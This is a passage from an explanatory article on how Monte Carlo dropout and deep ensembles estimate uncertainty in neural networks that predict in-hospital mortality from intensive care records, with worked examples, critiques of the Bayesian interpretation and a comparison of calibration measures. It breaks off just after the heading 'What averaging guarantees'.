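# How Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles estimate uncertainty in clinical risk prediction from patient records

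## Predicting risk from patient records, and what a single risk figure leaves out

Clinical risk prediction means estimating how likely a patient is to have some outcome, such as death in hospital, from what clinicians have recorded so far. Doctors have long done this with scores simple enough to work out by hand, such as the Apgar score for newborns (1952) and the Simplified Acute Physiology Score for intensive care (1984). Neural networks now do it from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, measurements, drugs, procedures and notes, and when each was recorded. For each patient, the network outputs one probability, the predicted risk.

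A predicted risk of 30% looks the same whether the network learned from thousands of similar patients or from hardly any. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout and deep ensembles are meant to reveal the difference by producing multiple predictions for the same patient and measuring how much they disagree. MC dropout runs one trained network many times, switching off random units each time, while a deep ensemble uses several networks trained separately.

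### The records

An electronic health record (EHR) is a list of events recorded at uneven times. In *Self-Supervised Transformer for Sparse and Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Time-Series*, Tipirneni and Reddy (2021) write each event as a triplet of time, variable and value, for example (3.2 hours, heart rate, 112). One patient may have thousands of triplets and another a few hundred, with different variables measured at different times.

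The lists are long but have many gaps. In MIMIC-III, the database behind most of the research, an average hospital admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results. In *Bi-Axial Transformers*, DeVries, Christensen and colleagues (2025) arranged 16 MIMIC-III variables on a grid of time points, and 65.5% of the cells were empty. For the 37 variables in PhysioNet 2012, another intensive care dataset, 84.3% were empty.

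Missing values in patient records carry information, because staff measure what worries them. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, plot the stay of a patient admitted after a cardiac arrest. Temperature readings are frequent at the start, when staff were actively controlling the patient's temperature, and less frequent later. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, found that how often a variable is missing correlates with whether the patient dies, a pattern known as informative missingness. A network can use this pattern, but it then learns the habits of a particular hospital along with the physiology of its patients, and those habits may not hold elsewhere.

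Three public databases supply most of the evidence.

| Database | Source | Years | Unit stays | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (adults) | One hospital in Boston | 2001–2012 | 53,423 | 38,597 |
| MIMIC-IV, version 3.1 | The same hospital | 2008–2022 | 94,458 | 65,366 |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals | 2014–2015 | 200,859 | 139,367 |

The MIMIC-III counts come from *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016). The MIMIC-IV counts come from that database's own documentation, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), which notes that implausible values may remain in the data. The two databases cover the same hospital and overlap in years, so testing a MIMIC-III model on MIMIC-IV is a weak test of how it would perform at a new hospital. eICU is a stronger test because the MIMIC hospital, in Boston, does not take part in the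 eICU programme (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database*). Recording also varies a good deal between the hospitals that do take part, and only 152 of the 208 have any entries in the table of drug infusions.

### The 48-hour mortality task

Most studies use the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict whether the patient will die before leaving hospital. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019) defined the version of this task that others reuse. It uses MIMIC-III data but excludes patients under 18, admissions with several intensive care stays or transfers between units, stays shorter than 48 hours, and stays with no observations in that window. This left 21,139 stays, of which 2,797 (13.23%) ended in death. The benchmark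 therefore provides no training data on patients who died or left intensive care within two days.

Harutyunyan and colleagues then convert the record to a regular grid, with one value per hour for each of 17 variables, including heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, pH and the Glasgow coma scale. They use the last reading in each hour. If an hour has no reading, they carry the previous one forward or, if there is none, fill in a preset normal value, such as 86 for heart rate or 7.4 for pH. A yes-or-no input for each variable, called a mask, marks whether the value is real or filled in. The result is 76 numbers for each of 48 hours.

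Many studies of uncertainty use this cohort, including *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020) and *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) still uses the 48-hour window. A shared task makes results comparable, but the standard test set has only 3,236 stays. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that most differences between their mortality models were not statistically significant, which they attributed to the small test set. Small differences between uncertainty methods on this benchmark may also be due to chance.

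### From a sequence to one probability

A recurrent network processes the hours in order. It carries along a list of numbers, the hidden state, which works as a running summary of the stay. One common design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), updates the summary like this:

h_t = (1 − z_t) h_{t−1} + z_t h̃_t

Here h_{t−1} is the summary after the previous hour, and h̃_t is a candidate summary that the network computes from the new measurements and the old summary. The gate z_t holds a number between 0 and 1 for each entry, which sets how much of the old entry the new one replaces. Another design, long short-term memory (LSTM), has more gates and a separate memory cell but works on the same principle. After hour 48, the network takes a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state and adds a constant to get a total, a. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), then converts this total to a predicted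 risk between 0 and 1. For example, a total of −0.85 gives a predicted risk of 0.30.

An attention-based network, or transformer, processes all the events at once. In Tipirneni and Reddy's model, each triplet first becomes a vector, the sum of one vector for the variable, one for the value and one for the time. The network then computes a relevance score between every pair of events and turns each event's scores into weights that add up to one. Each event's new vector is the weighted average of transformed vectors from all the events. The new vector for a high lactate reading can therefore include information from a blood pressure reading ten hours earlier, without that information passing through ten updates of a hidden state. After several such layers, the network pools the vectors into one, adds age and other background facts, and computes a single probability. The events don't have to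 be placed on a grid or supplemented with invented values. However, the network has to score every pair of events, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of events.

Training is much the same for both designs. It adjusts the network's weights, the thousands or millions of numbers inside it, until the predicted risks fit the training patients' known outcomes as well as possible. This produces one set of weights, and so one predicted risk per patient.

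### Two kinds of uncertainty behind one number

Two patients with septic shock may have records that match in every recorded feature over the first 48 hours, yet one dies and the other goes home. Perhaps the bacteria in one of them resisted the antibiotic, and the laboratory had not yet found this out. If 30% of patients with such a record die, 30% is the correct risk estimate, and a million more of these records would not help predict which patients will die. The uncertainty about the outcome that remains given the recorded features is called aleatoric uncertainty. Meijerink and colleagues point out that more patients from the same source cannot remove it, but adding a feature or measuring an existing one better may.

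A patient may have a rare metabolic disease when the training data contain only three similar patients, one of whom died. Two networks could fit the training data equally well but predict risks of 5% and 60% for the new patient. This uncertainty about the right predicted risk, due to limited data or an imperfect model, is called epistemic uncertainty. Data from three hundred more such patients would reduce it.

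Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate in practice. Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling the Uncertainty in Electronic Health Records*, trained a network on the mortality task to estimate only aleatoric uncertainty, aiming to capture the effect of noisy and missing entries. They then deleted growing shares of the raw measurements from the test patients. As they expected, the median uncertainty rose and the predictions got worse. But a record missing nine tenths of its data is also unlike the training records, so part of the rise may reflect epistemic uncertainty.

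A single probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty is present, because both patients can have a predicted risk of 30%. Meijerink and colleagues note that ordinary classifiers often give unjustifiably confident probabilities for cases far from the training data. An unfamiliar patient therefore doesn't reliably get a cautious figure near 50%, and the patient with the rare disease might just as easily get 2% as 30%.

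### Averaging over plausible networks

The standard way to bring epistemic uncertainty in is to stop relying on one set of weights. Many different settings fit the training data about equally well, and the prediction should take account of all of them:

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

- y is the outcome, 1 for death and 0 for survival.
- x is the new patient's record.
- w is one complete setting of all the network's weights.
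- D is the training data, the records and outcomes of past patients.
- p(y|x,w) is the probability of the outcome according to the network with weights w. For y = 1 it is that network's predicted risk.
- p(w|D), the posterior, measures how plausible the setting w is in light of the training data.
- The integral sign and dw mean adding up over every possible setting, each counted in proportion to its plausibility.
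- p(y|x), the predictive distribution, is the resulting average.

Suppose there were only three plausible settings, all equally likely. They give patient A risks of 29%, 30% and 31%, and patient B risks of 10%, 30% and 50%. The average is 30% for both patients, which hides how much more the settings disagree about patient B. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.30 is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. This total is the average of the outcome variances under each setting plus the variance of the risks between settings. The two parts are 0.2099 and 0.0001 for patient A, and about 0.183 and 0.027 for patient B. Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records* that the averaged prediction contains both sources of uncertainty, and that separating them requires the spread of risks before averaging. Later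 measures built on entropy and mutual information use the same spread.

For a real network nobody can compute the integral exactly. The trouble begins with the posterior, which Bayes' rule gives as

p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / ∫ p(D|w′) p(w′) dw′

where p(w) describes which weights were plausible before any data, and p(D|w) is the probability of the training outcomes under weights w. The denominator is itself an integral over every possible setting w′. One of Che and colleagues' GRU models has 99 inputs and 100 hidden units, which by the GRU equations makes about 60,000 weights in the recurrent layer alone. Trying just ten values for each would take 10^60,000 evaluations. Algebra offers no shortcut either, since the weights pass through sigmoids and other curved functions again and again over the hours, and the resulting posterior has no known formula.

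We can approximate the integral by choosing M weight settings w₁, …, w_M that stand in for draws from the posterior, computing a predicted risk with each, and taking the average. MC dropout and deep ensembles are two ways of choosing the settings. Even an exact integral would cover only the weights of one chosen design. Epistemic uncertainty also includes whether a different design or different inputs would have been better, and Meijerink and colleagues observe that the machine learning literature often leaves this out.

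### Measuring how good the risks are

Five measures recur in the studies. Below, N is the number of patients, pᵢ is the predicted risk of patient i, and yᵢ is that patient's outcome.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving every risk leaves it unchanged.

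**The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)** summarises precision across all levels of recall. At a given threshold, precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that were flagged. Ranking patients at random gives an AUPRC of about the death rate, here 0.13. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) reports that published results on the MIMIC-III task typically reach an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 and an AUPRC of 0.53 to 0.62. It also reports that complex models combining several data types rarely come with calibration results.

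**Negative log-likelihood**, which training usually minimises, is −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]. It penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss for a patient who died is 1.2 if the predicted risk of death was 30% and 4.6 if it was 1%.

**The Brier score** is the mean squared error of the predicted risks, (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)². It penalizes errors less severely, because no single patient's squared error can exceed 1. Lower is better for both scores.

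**Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures calibration, or how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. Meijerink and colleagues sort patients into ten bins by predicted risk (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compute Σ (n_b/N) |p̄_b − ō_b|, where n_b is the number of patients in bin b, N the total number of patients, p̄_b the bin's average predicted risk and ō_b the share who died. Bins with more patients get more weight. If a model's predicted risks average 13%, at most about a quarter of patients can have a predicted risk above 50%, so a low ECE may not show whether the model is well calibrated for the sickest patients.

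A well-calibrated model can also make large errors about individual patients. In a hypothetical example, three models predict the risk of death for 200 patients in four groups of 50. Model A uses only age, model B uses only kidney function, and model C gives every patient the overall death rate.

| Group | Deaths | True risk | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, failing kidneys | 45 of 50 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
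| Older, healthy kidneys | 5 of 50 | 10% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Younger, failing kidneys | 5 of 50 | 10% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Younger, healthy kidneys | 5 of 50 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

All three models have an ECE of zero. Of the 100 patients to whom model A gives a 50% risk of death, exactly 50 die, and of the 100 to whom it gives 10%, 10 die. The same holds for model B. Model C predicts 30% for every patient, and 30% of them die. Model C has a worse Brier score, 0.21 against 0.17 for the others, but A and B have the same Brier score and the same AUROC of 0.74. Yet their predictions differ by 40 percentage points for half of the patients. Both models give older patients with failing kidneys the same risk, which is 40 points too low.

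Dusenberry and colleagues found the same kind of disagreement among recurrent networks they trained on MIMIC-III. The networks differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They were well calibrated and had nearly identical scores over the whole population, but for some patients their predicted risks varied enough to change which clinical decision came out as best.

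## Monte Carlo dropout: many runs of one network

MC dropout gets all its weight settings from a single trained network. It builds on dropout, which switches off random units during training. Srivastava and colleagues proposed dropout in 2014 to keep networks from overfitting, or learning chance features of the training data. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argued that switching units off at prediction time as well gives an estimate of uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout can be used this way without retraining.

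### The algorithm

The dropout rate, p, is the probability of switching off any one unit. (Gal and Ghahramani use p for the probability of keeping a unit, so their formulas look different from the ones below.)

1. During training, draw a new mask each time a patient's record goes through the network. The mask has one entry per unit, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Multiply each unit's output by its entry, then divide by 1 − p so that the average output stays the same. Adjust the weights using the same mask.
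2. At prediction time, keep drawing masks. Standard practice is to turn dropout off at this point and compute one predicted risk with all the units.
3. Run the new patient's record through the network T times, with a new mask each time. Each run, or pass, gives one predicted risk, r_t.
4. Compute the mean risk, r̄ = (1/T) Σ r_t, and a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation, √[(1/T) Σ (r_t − r̄)²].

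The record and the trained weights stay the same from pass to pass, so all the spread in predictions comes from the masks. Recurrent networks and transformers require further choices, such as whether to use the same mask for all 48 hours.

### A worked example

Suppose that dropout acts only on the last layer of a network, which has three units. Each unit contributes its output times its weight to a total, the logit a, which the sigmoid converts to a risk. For one patient the contributions are 1.0, −0.5 and −2.0, with no added constant. With dropout off, the logit is −1.5 and the predicted risk is 18%.

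With p = 0.2, dividing by 0.8 makes each surviving contribution 1.25 times as large. Three units allow eight masks.

| Units kept | Probability | Logit | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.2% | −1.875 | 13% |
| Second and third | 12.8% | −3.125 | 4% |
| First and third | 12.8% | −1.25 | 22% |
| First and second | 12.8% | 0.625 | 65% |
| First only | 3.2% | 1.25 | 78% |
| Second only | 3.2% | −0.625 | 35% |
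| Third only | 3.2% | −2.5 | 8% |
| None | 0.8% | 0 | 50% |

Over all eight masks, the mean risk is 23% and the standard deviation is 21 percentage points. The mean risk differs from 18% because the sigmoid is curved, so averaging risks isn't the same as averaging logits. A real network has far too many masks to list, so MC dropout samples them.

For the logit there is a simple formula. A contribution c becomes c/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is c and its variance is c² p/(1 − p). The mask entries are independent, so the variances add up:

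Var(a) = p/(1 − p) × Σ cᵢ²

The squared contributions sum to 1 + 0.25 + 4 = 5.25. With p = 0.2, the variance is 1.31 and the standard deviation is 1.15. One standard deviation either side of −1.5 corresponds to risks from about 7% to 41%. With p = 0.5 and the same weights, the standard deviation is 2.29 and the range runs from about 2% to 69%. The patient and the training data are the same in both cases, so the range is wider only because the developer chose a different p.

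The formula directly measures how large the contributions are. The number of training patients affects the result only through the learned weights, which help determine those contributions. If a second patient's record barely activates the three units, giving contributions of 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, the predicted risk with p = 0.2 is 45%. One standard deviation either way runs only from 42% to 48%. A patient with this narrow range could be of a very common type or unlike anyone in the training data.

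### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani argue that this spread reflects epistemic uncertainty because dropout training approximates the posterior over weights, p(w|D). Their argument uses variational inference, which fits a distribution q(w) from a simple family as closely as possible to the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from the posterior, as the average of log(q/p) over weights drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions match and large when q gives high probability to weights that are implausible under the posterior.

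**The family.** Let θⱼ be the learned weights on unit j's outgoing connections, with the division by 1 − p already included. Under q, independently for each unit,

wⱼ = θⱼ with probability 1 − p, and wⱼ = 0 with probability p.

Drawing weights from q is therefore the same as drawing a mask. A layer of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible weight settings, but a single set of learned weights θ determines all of them.

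**The objective.** Bayes' rule lets us rewrite the divergence as

KL(q(w) ‖ p(w|D)) = −∫ q(w) log p(D|w) dw + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) + log p(D)

The last term doesn't depend on θ, so training can ignore it. The first term gets smaller as the masked networks fit the training patients' outcomes better. Computing it exactly requires averaging over every mask, but one random mask per patient gives an unbiased estimate. That estimate is the negative log-likelihood that dropout training already minimises.

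**The weight decay.** The middle term penalises q for moving away from the prior p(w). Take a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation 1/l. In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani replace each of q's two possible values for wⱼ with an extremely narrow Gaussian. With enough units, the divergence is then roughly a weighted sum of two parts. The Gaussian at θⱼ has weight 1 − p and adds l²‖θⱼ‖²/2, where ‖θⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The Gaussian at zero adds nothing that depends on θ. After division by the number of training patients, N, the whole objective is

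(1/N) Σₙ −log p(yₙ|xₙ, wₙ) + λ Σⱼ ‖θⱼ‖², with λ = (1 − p) l²/(2N)

The second part is weight decay, a penalty on large weights that developers often use anyway. So ordinary dropout training with weight decay already approximately fits q to the posterior. With p = 0.2 and l = 1, λ should be 0.00004 for 10,000 patients and a tenth of that for 100,000.

Gal and Ghahramani supported the theory with experiments in which networks trained on atmospheric carbon dioxide readings made predictions far beyond the last reading. Ordinary dropout predicted an implausible value with high confidence. The average of the MC dropout passes was no better, but the passes were widely spread. This spread kept growing with distance from the data in networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose outputs have no upper limit, but levelled off in networks with tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1. The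 hidden state of a standard GRU is bounded in the same way, so dropout on the last layer of such a network can produce only a limited spread, however unusual the patient's record.

Gal and Ghahramani also warn in the appendix that the spread is not calibrated. A standard deviation of 5 is high if most cases have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have ones between 10 and 15. They suggest comparing each case with others from the same model. The spread is therefore more useful for ranking patients by uncertainty than as an error bar.

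### More patients need not mean less spread

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as records accumulate, but Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer argued in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the spread from MC dropout may not. Foong, Burt and colleagues summarise the argument in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). Duplicating every training record doesn't change MC dropout's predictions, and in a linear model the spread doesn't shrink as the dataset grows if the dropout rate and weight decay stay fixed.

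Both points follow from the objective. It uses the average loss per patient, and copying every record leaves an average unchanged. An exact posterior would become narrower, because it would count each copy as new evidence. For the linear case, take a model with one weight that predicts y as w times x, trained on squared error. Dropout training leads to

w = S_xy / [S_xx/(1 − p) + λ]

where S_xy is the average of x times y over the training data and S_xx is the average of x². Both averages settle down as patients are added, and so does w. The standard deviation of the prediction is √(p/(1 − p)) × |wx|. With p = 0.2 that is half the size of the prediction itself, whether the model learned from a hundred patients or a million. In exact Bayesian inference, it would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

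For the spread to narrow as the dataset grows, the dropout rate has to come down. Foong and colleagues note that, for a given prior, the theory requires the weight decay λ to fall with more data, but in the formula above a smaller λ makes w larger, which widens the spread. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) cautions that the dropout rate leaves dropout uncertainty effectively "fixed in advance", and suggests learning the rate instead.

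A larger network can also reduce the spread by dividing the same logit among more units. Thirty contributions of −0.05 still add up to −1.5, but their squares sum to only 0.075. Dropout training encourages this because a prediction that depends on a few units fits badly whenever those units are dropped. How much the spread shrinks depends on the network and the data, and it is not guaranteed to follow the 1/√N rule.

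Foong and colleagues saw the problem in an experiment on ship propulsion data with 14 inputs. They started with five training examples, then added the example whose predictions had the largest spread and retrained, repeating this 50 times. A good uncertainty estimate should direct the search towards unfamiliar examples. MC dropout missed many clusters because its spread stayed high in clusters it had already sampled heavily. With one hidden layer, the final error was 0.69, compared with 0.22 for random picking. With two to four layers, the method did about as well as random picking or slightly better. A Gaussian process, used as a stand-in for exact inference in a very wide network, cut the error from 0.12 to 0.04.

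### Learning the dropout rate

Developers usually try several dropout rates and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data. In astronomy, for example, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports the highest accuracy for rates between 8% and 18%, and uses 12.5%. For the same weights, the logit formula gives a standard deviation 1.6 times as large at 18% as at 8%. Choosing the rate for accuracy therefore still allows large differences in how uncertain the model appears.

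Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, instead learn the rate during training, along with the weights. This requires a part of the KL term that doesn't matter when p is fixed. For a layer with K units, the penalty becomes

(1/N) × [(1 − p)(l²/2)‖θ‖² − K H(p)], with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so the penalty pushes the dropout rate p towards 0.5. This push is strong when there are few patients, especially in large layers. As the number of patients, N, grows, the penalty weakens and fitting the data pushes the rate towards zero. N now affects the spread through p as well as through the weights.

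Training also has to work out how a tiny change in p would alter the loss, which is impossible if mask entries jump between 0 and 1. Gal and colleagues replace the jump with a steep but smooth curve:

z = sigmoid{ [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / t }

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant (0.1 in their code). The result z is nearly always close to 1, which switches the unit off, or close to 0, which leaves it on. Multiplying the unit's output by 1 − z therefore has almost the same effect as an ordinary mask, but z changes smoothly with p.

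In a test on artificial data, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 with 10 data points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty also fell. On images of handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers dropped to zero as the training set grew. Accuracy on the digits was 98.6%, the same as with hand-tuned dropout, so the main gains were in the spread of the predictions and the time saved on tuning.

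Concrete Dropout is a good answer to the objection about dataset size, but each layer still has one rate for all patients. If dropout acts only on the last layer and the weights stay the same, changing p multiplies every patient's logit standard deviation by the same factor, so the ranking of patients by that standard deviation doesn't change. Learning the rate can correct a spread that is too wide or too narrow overall, but it helps much less if the wrong patients have the widest spread.

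### How Bayesian is the approximation?

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a gap in the derivation. The distribution q puts all its probability on a finite list of weight settings, while a Gaussian prior gives every single setting a probability of exactly zero. The KL divergence between them is then undefined, so there is nothing to minimise. (The paper also shows that one popular prior generally leads to no valid posterior. That criticism applies to Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by continuous random noise, and not to the on-off masks of MC dropout.)

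Gal and Ghahramani used narrow Gaussians to work around the gap. Gal later proposed another workaround, which restricts both distributions to a fine grid of values. Hron and colleagues proved that the two approaches lead to the same objective as the Gaussians become narrower or the grid finer, once we subtract a constant that grows without limit but doesn't depend on θ. Their result soundly defines what the training procedure minimises without changing the procedure. The main question they left open is whether the minimum is a sensible approximation to the posterior.

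Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, argue that MC dropout approximates Bayesian inference poorly. They fitted a model with ten weights, small enough to have an exact formula for the posterior. MC dropout allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings of those weights, and none of them matched the true model, so MC dropout gave the true model a probability of zero. Its divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with between 0.8 and 4.2 for several Gaussian approximations.

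The zero probability doesn't seem a serious problem in itself. Any finite collection of networks, including a deep ensemble, will almost certainly miss the exact true weights, and a clinician needs good predicted risks rather than correct weights. The location of the settings matters more. Every setting in MC dropout is the same θ with some entries deleted, just as the eight masks in the worked example all use subsets of the same three contributions. The data determine θ, but the design of the method determines how entries are deleted. Le Folgoc and colleagues point out that q therefore has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one, so these peaks aren't evidence that the method has found different explanations of the data.

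Their other complaint is that the developer sets the mask probabilities instead of learning them from the data. They suggest interpreting MC dropout as a change to the model, a prior belief that many weights are zero, combined with a single best guess for the remaining weights. Concrete Dropout partly addresses the complaint about mask probabilities by fitting one rate per layer. Researchers seem to have settled on a cautious label for MC dropout. *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning* (Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025), which compares eight methods on pulse signals, lists it as "Bayesian inspired".

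### Patients between two groups

If a hospital's training data include many patients under 40 and many over 70 but nobody in between, the prediction for a 55-year-old should be more uncertain than the predictions for patients in either group. Foong and colleagues proved that some MC dropout networks cannot produce this higher uncertainty.

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no dropout on the inputs. A ReLU outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged if it is positive. Write uᵢ(x) for the output of unit i given record x, and vᵢ for its weight in the final sum. The logit variance is then the formula from the worked example, with cᵢ = vᵢuᵢ(x):

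Var(a) = p/(1 − p) × Σ vᵢ² uᵢ(x)²

Along a straight line between two records, each uᵢ(x)² is either flat or curves upwards, and the same is true of their sum. The sum therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at the two records. If a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old both have a logit standard deviation of at most 0.2, so does a 55-year-old whose other measurements lie halfway between theirs. This holds for every set of weights and every dropout rate, so neither better tuning nor Concrete Dropout can change it.

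Foong and colleagues compared MC dropout with two methods that closely approximate exact inference, using artificial data with two clusters. Both methods were markedly more uncertain between the clusters than near them, while MC dropout was as confident in the gap as at the data. MC dropout's confidence in the gap is therefore a fault of its approximation to exact inference.

The theorem doesn't apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers and enough units, MC dropout can produce almost any pattern of averages and variances, at any dropout rate. In practice, though, training didn't produce the right patterns. The standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding layers didn't help. When they started from weights that already gave high uncertainty in the gap, further training removed it, which suggests that the training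 objective is at least part of the cause.

When dropout also applies to the inputs, even a deep network cannot have a small variance for two cases whose average outputs are very different. It couldn't predict very low risk for one patient and very high risk for another with little uncertainty in both predictions, at least on the logit scale.

It is unclear how much of this applies to patient records. Foong and colleagues studied small regression problems and say their results matter most when there are few inputs. The benchmark mortality task has 3,648 inputs per patient, and with so many, few patients lie between two others. Foong and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover recurrent networks, but it does show that the structure of the approximation can produce a narrow spread even where the training data contain no similar patients.

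### How many passes, and at what cost

Using a finite number of passes, T, adds sampling noise. The typical error in the mean risk is the standard deviation of the risks divided by √T. In the worked example, the patient's risks have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so the errors are roughly as follows.

| Passes (T) | Typical error in mean risk | Typical error in standard deviation |
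|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 30 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots, but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the average. For this patient 10 would be too few, because two calculations from the same record could easily give mean risks nine percentage points apart. A patient whose passes agree closely needs far fewer passes than this one. Reusing a fixed set of masks would make the result repeatable, but no more accurate. Extra passes reduce only the sampling noise, which brings the result closer to the spread that θ and p imply but does not bring q closer to the true posterior.

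Training takes no more computation than for any other dropout network, and there is only one set of weights to store. Prediction takes T times as much computation as a single pass, or less if dropout acts only on the later layers, because the earlier layers then run only once. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, in which case the clinician waits no longer than for a single prediction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) points out that this may not be possible on limited hardware, where MC dropout is clearly slower.

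A formula can sometimes replace sampling, as in the worked example, where it gives the logit's standard deviation as 1.15. *Single-shot Bayesian approximation for neural networks* (2023) extends the idea to whole networks by computing the mean and variance layer by layer. In its regression tests, one such calculation gave uncertainty intervals about as wide as those from MC dropout with 30 passes.

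## Deep ensembles: several networks trained separately

A deep ensemble gets its weight settings by training the same network several times from scratch. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, partly because they doubted that MC dropout approximates the posterior. They argued that any sensible approximation has to depend on the training data, but a dropout rate that the developer fixes in advance does not. With a fixed rate, MC dropout looks more like an average over many related networks, so they asked how well an average over unrelated networks would do.

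### The algorithm

1. Choose one network design and a number of members, M. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each member its own random starting weights.
3. Train each member on all the training patients, in its own random order, with a proper scoring rule as the loss.
4. Run a new patient's record through every member once. Compute the mean risk and the spread of the M predicted risks, just as for the passes of MC dropout.

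A proper scoring rule is a loss that is lowest, on average, when the predicted risk equals the true risk. If 30% of patients with a certain record die, predicting p for all of them gives an average Brier score of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is lowest at p = 0.3. The average absolute error, 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, is lowest at p = 0, so a network trained on it would learn to predict zero risk for these patients. Most risk models already meet the requirement because they are trained on negative log-likelihood, which is also a proper scoring rule.

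The original method also included an optional step called adversarial training. For each training example, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues made a copy with every input shifted by 1% of its range in whichever direction raised the loss, then trained on both the original and the copy. This improved results on handwritten digits for every ensemble size. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit faded as more networks were added. Later users have mostly dropped the step. The five-member ensemble that Meijerink and colleagues trained on the mortality task used only random starting weights and shuffled data, and *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes the standard method the same way. Adversarial training also suits patient records poorly, because shifting a yes-or-no input by 1% creates a record that could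 not exist.

### Why the members differ

We can picture each possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, with the training loss as its height. Training starts at a random place and moves downhill. For logistic regression, the map has a single lowest point, and every run ends there. A neural network's map has many low-lying areas, so where a run ends depends on where it started.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) examined these areas using image classifiers. Two networks can have different weights but make the same predictions, for example if two hidden units are swapped along with their connections, so the researchers also counted how often two networks gave the same image different labels. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed, while networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more, despite similar accuracy.

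Fort and colleagues then made variants of one trained network in several ways, including dropout. The variants' predictions stayed close to those of the original and did not overlap with those of networks trained from other starting points. They also tested the networks on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all predictions are identical. It was 0.384 between separately trained networks, 0.155 for random steps away from one solution, and 0.034 for the least varied of the sampling methods they tested. Unlike a deep ensemble, which includes several solutions, MC dropout explores only the area around one.

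The loss rises along a straight line between two solutions, but researchers have found curved paths between them along which it stays low. The predictions still change along these paths, so two connected networks can be equally good and still make different predictions.

Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights contribute more to the differences between networks than the order of the data does. Even with both fixed, runs on a graphics processor did not give exactly the same predictions. Dusenberry and colleagues trained 200 recurrent networks on patient records, changing only the seed, and found that these networks also reached different solutions.

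The members still learn from the same patients, with the same network design and the same rules for filling in missing values. If the filled-in values mislead one member, they probably mislead the others in the same way. Nothing in training forces the members to disagree about a patient unlike any they have seen.

### What averaging guarantees

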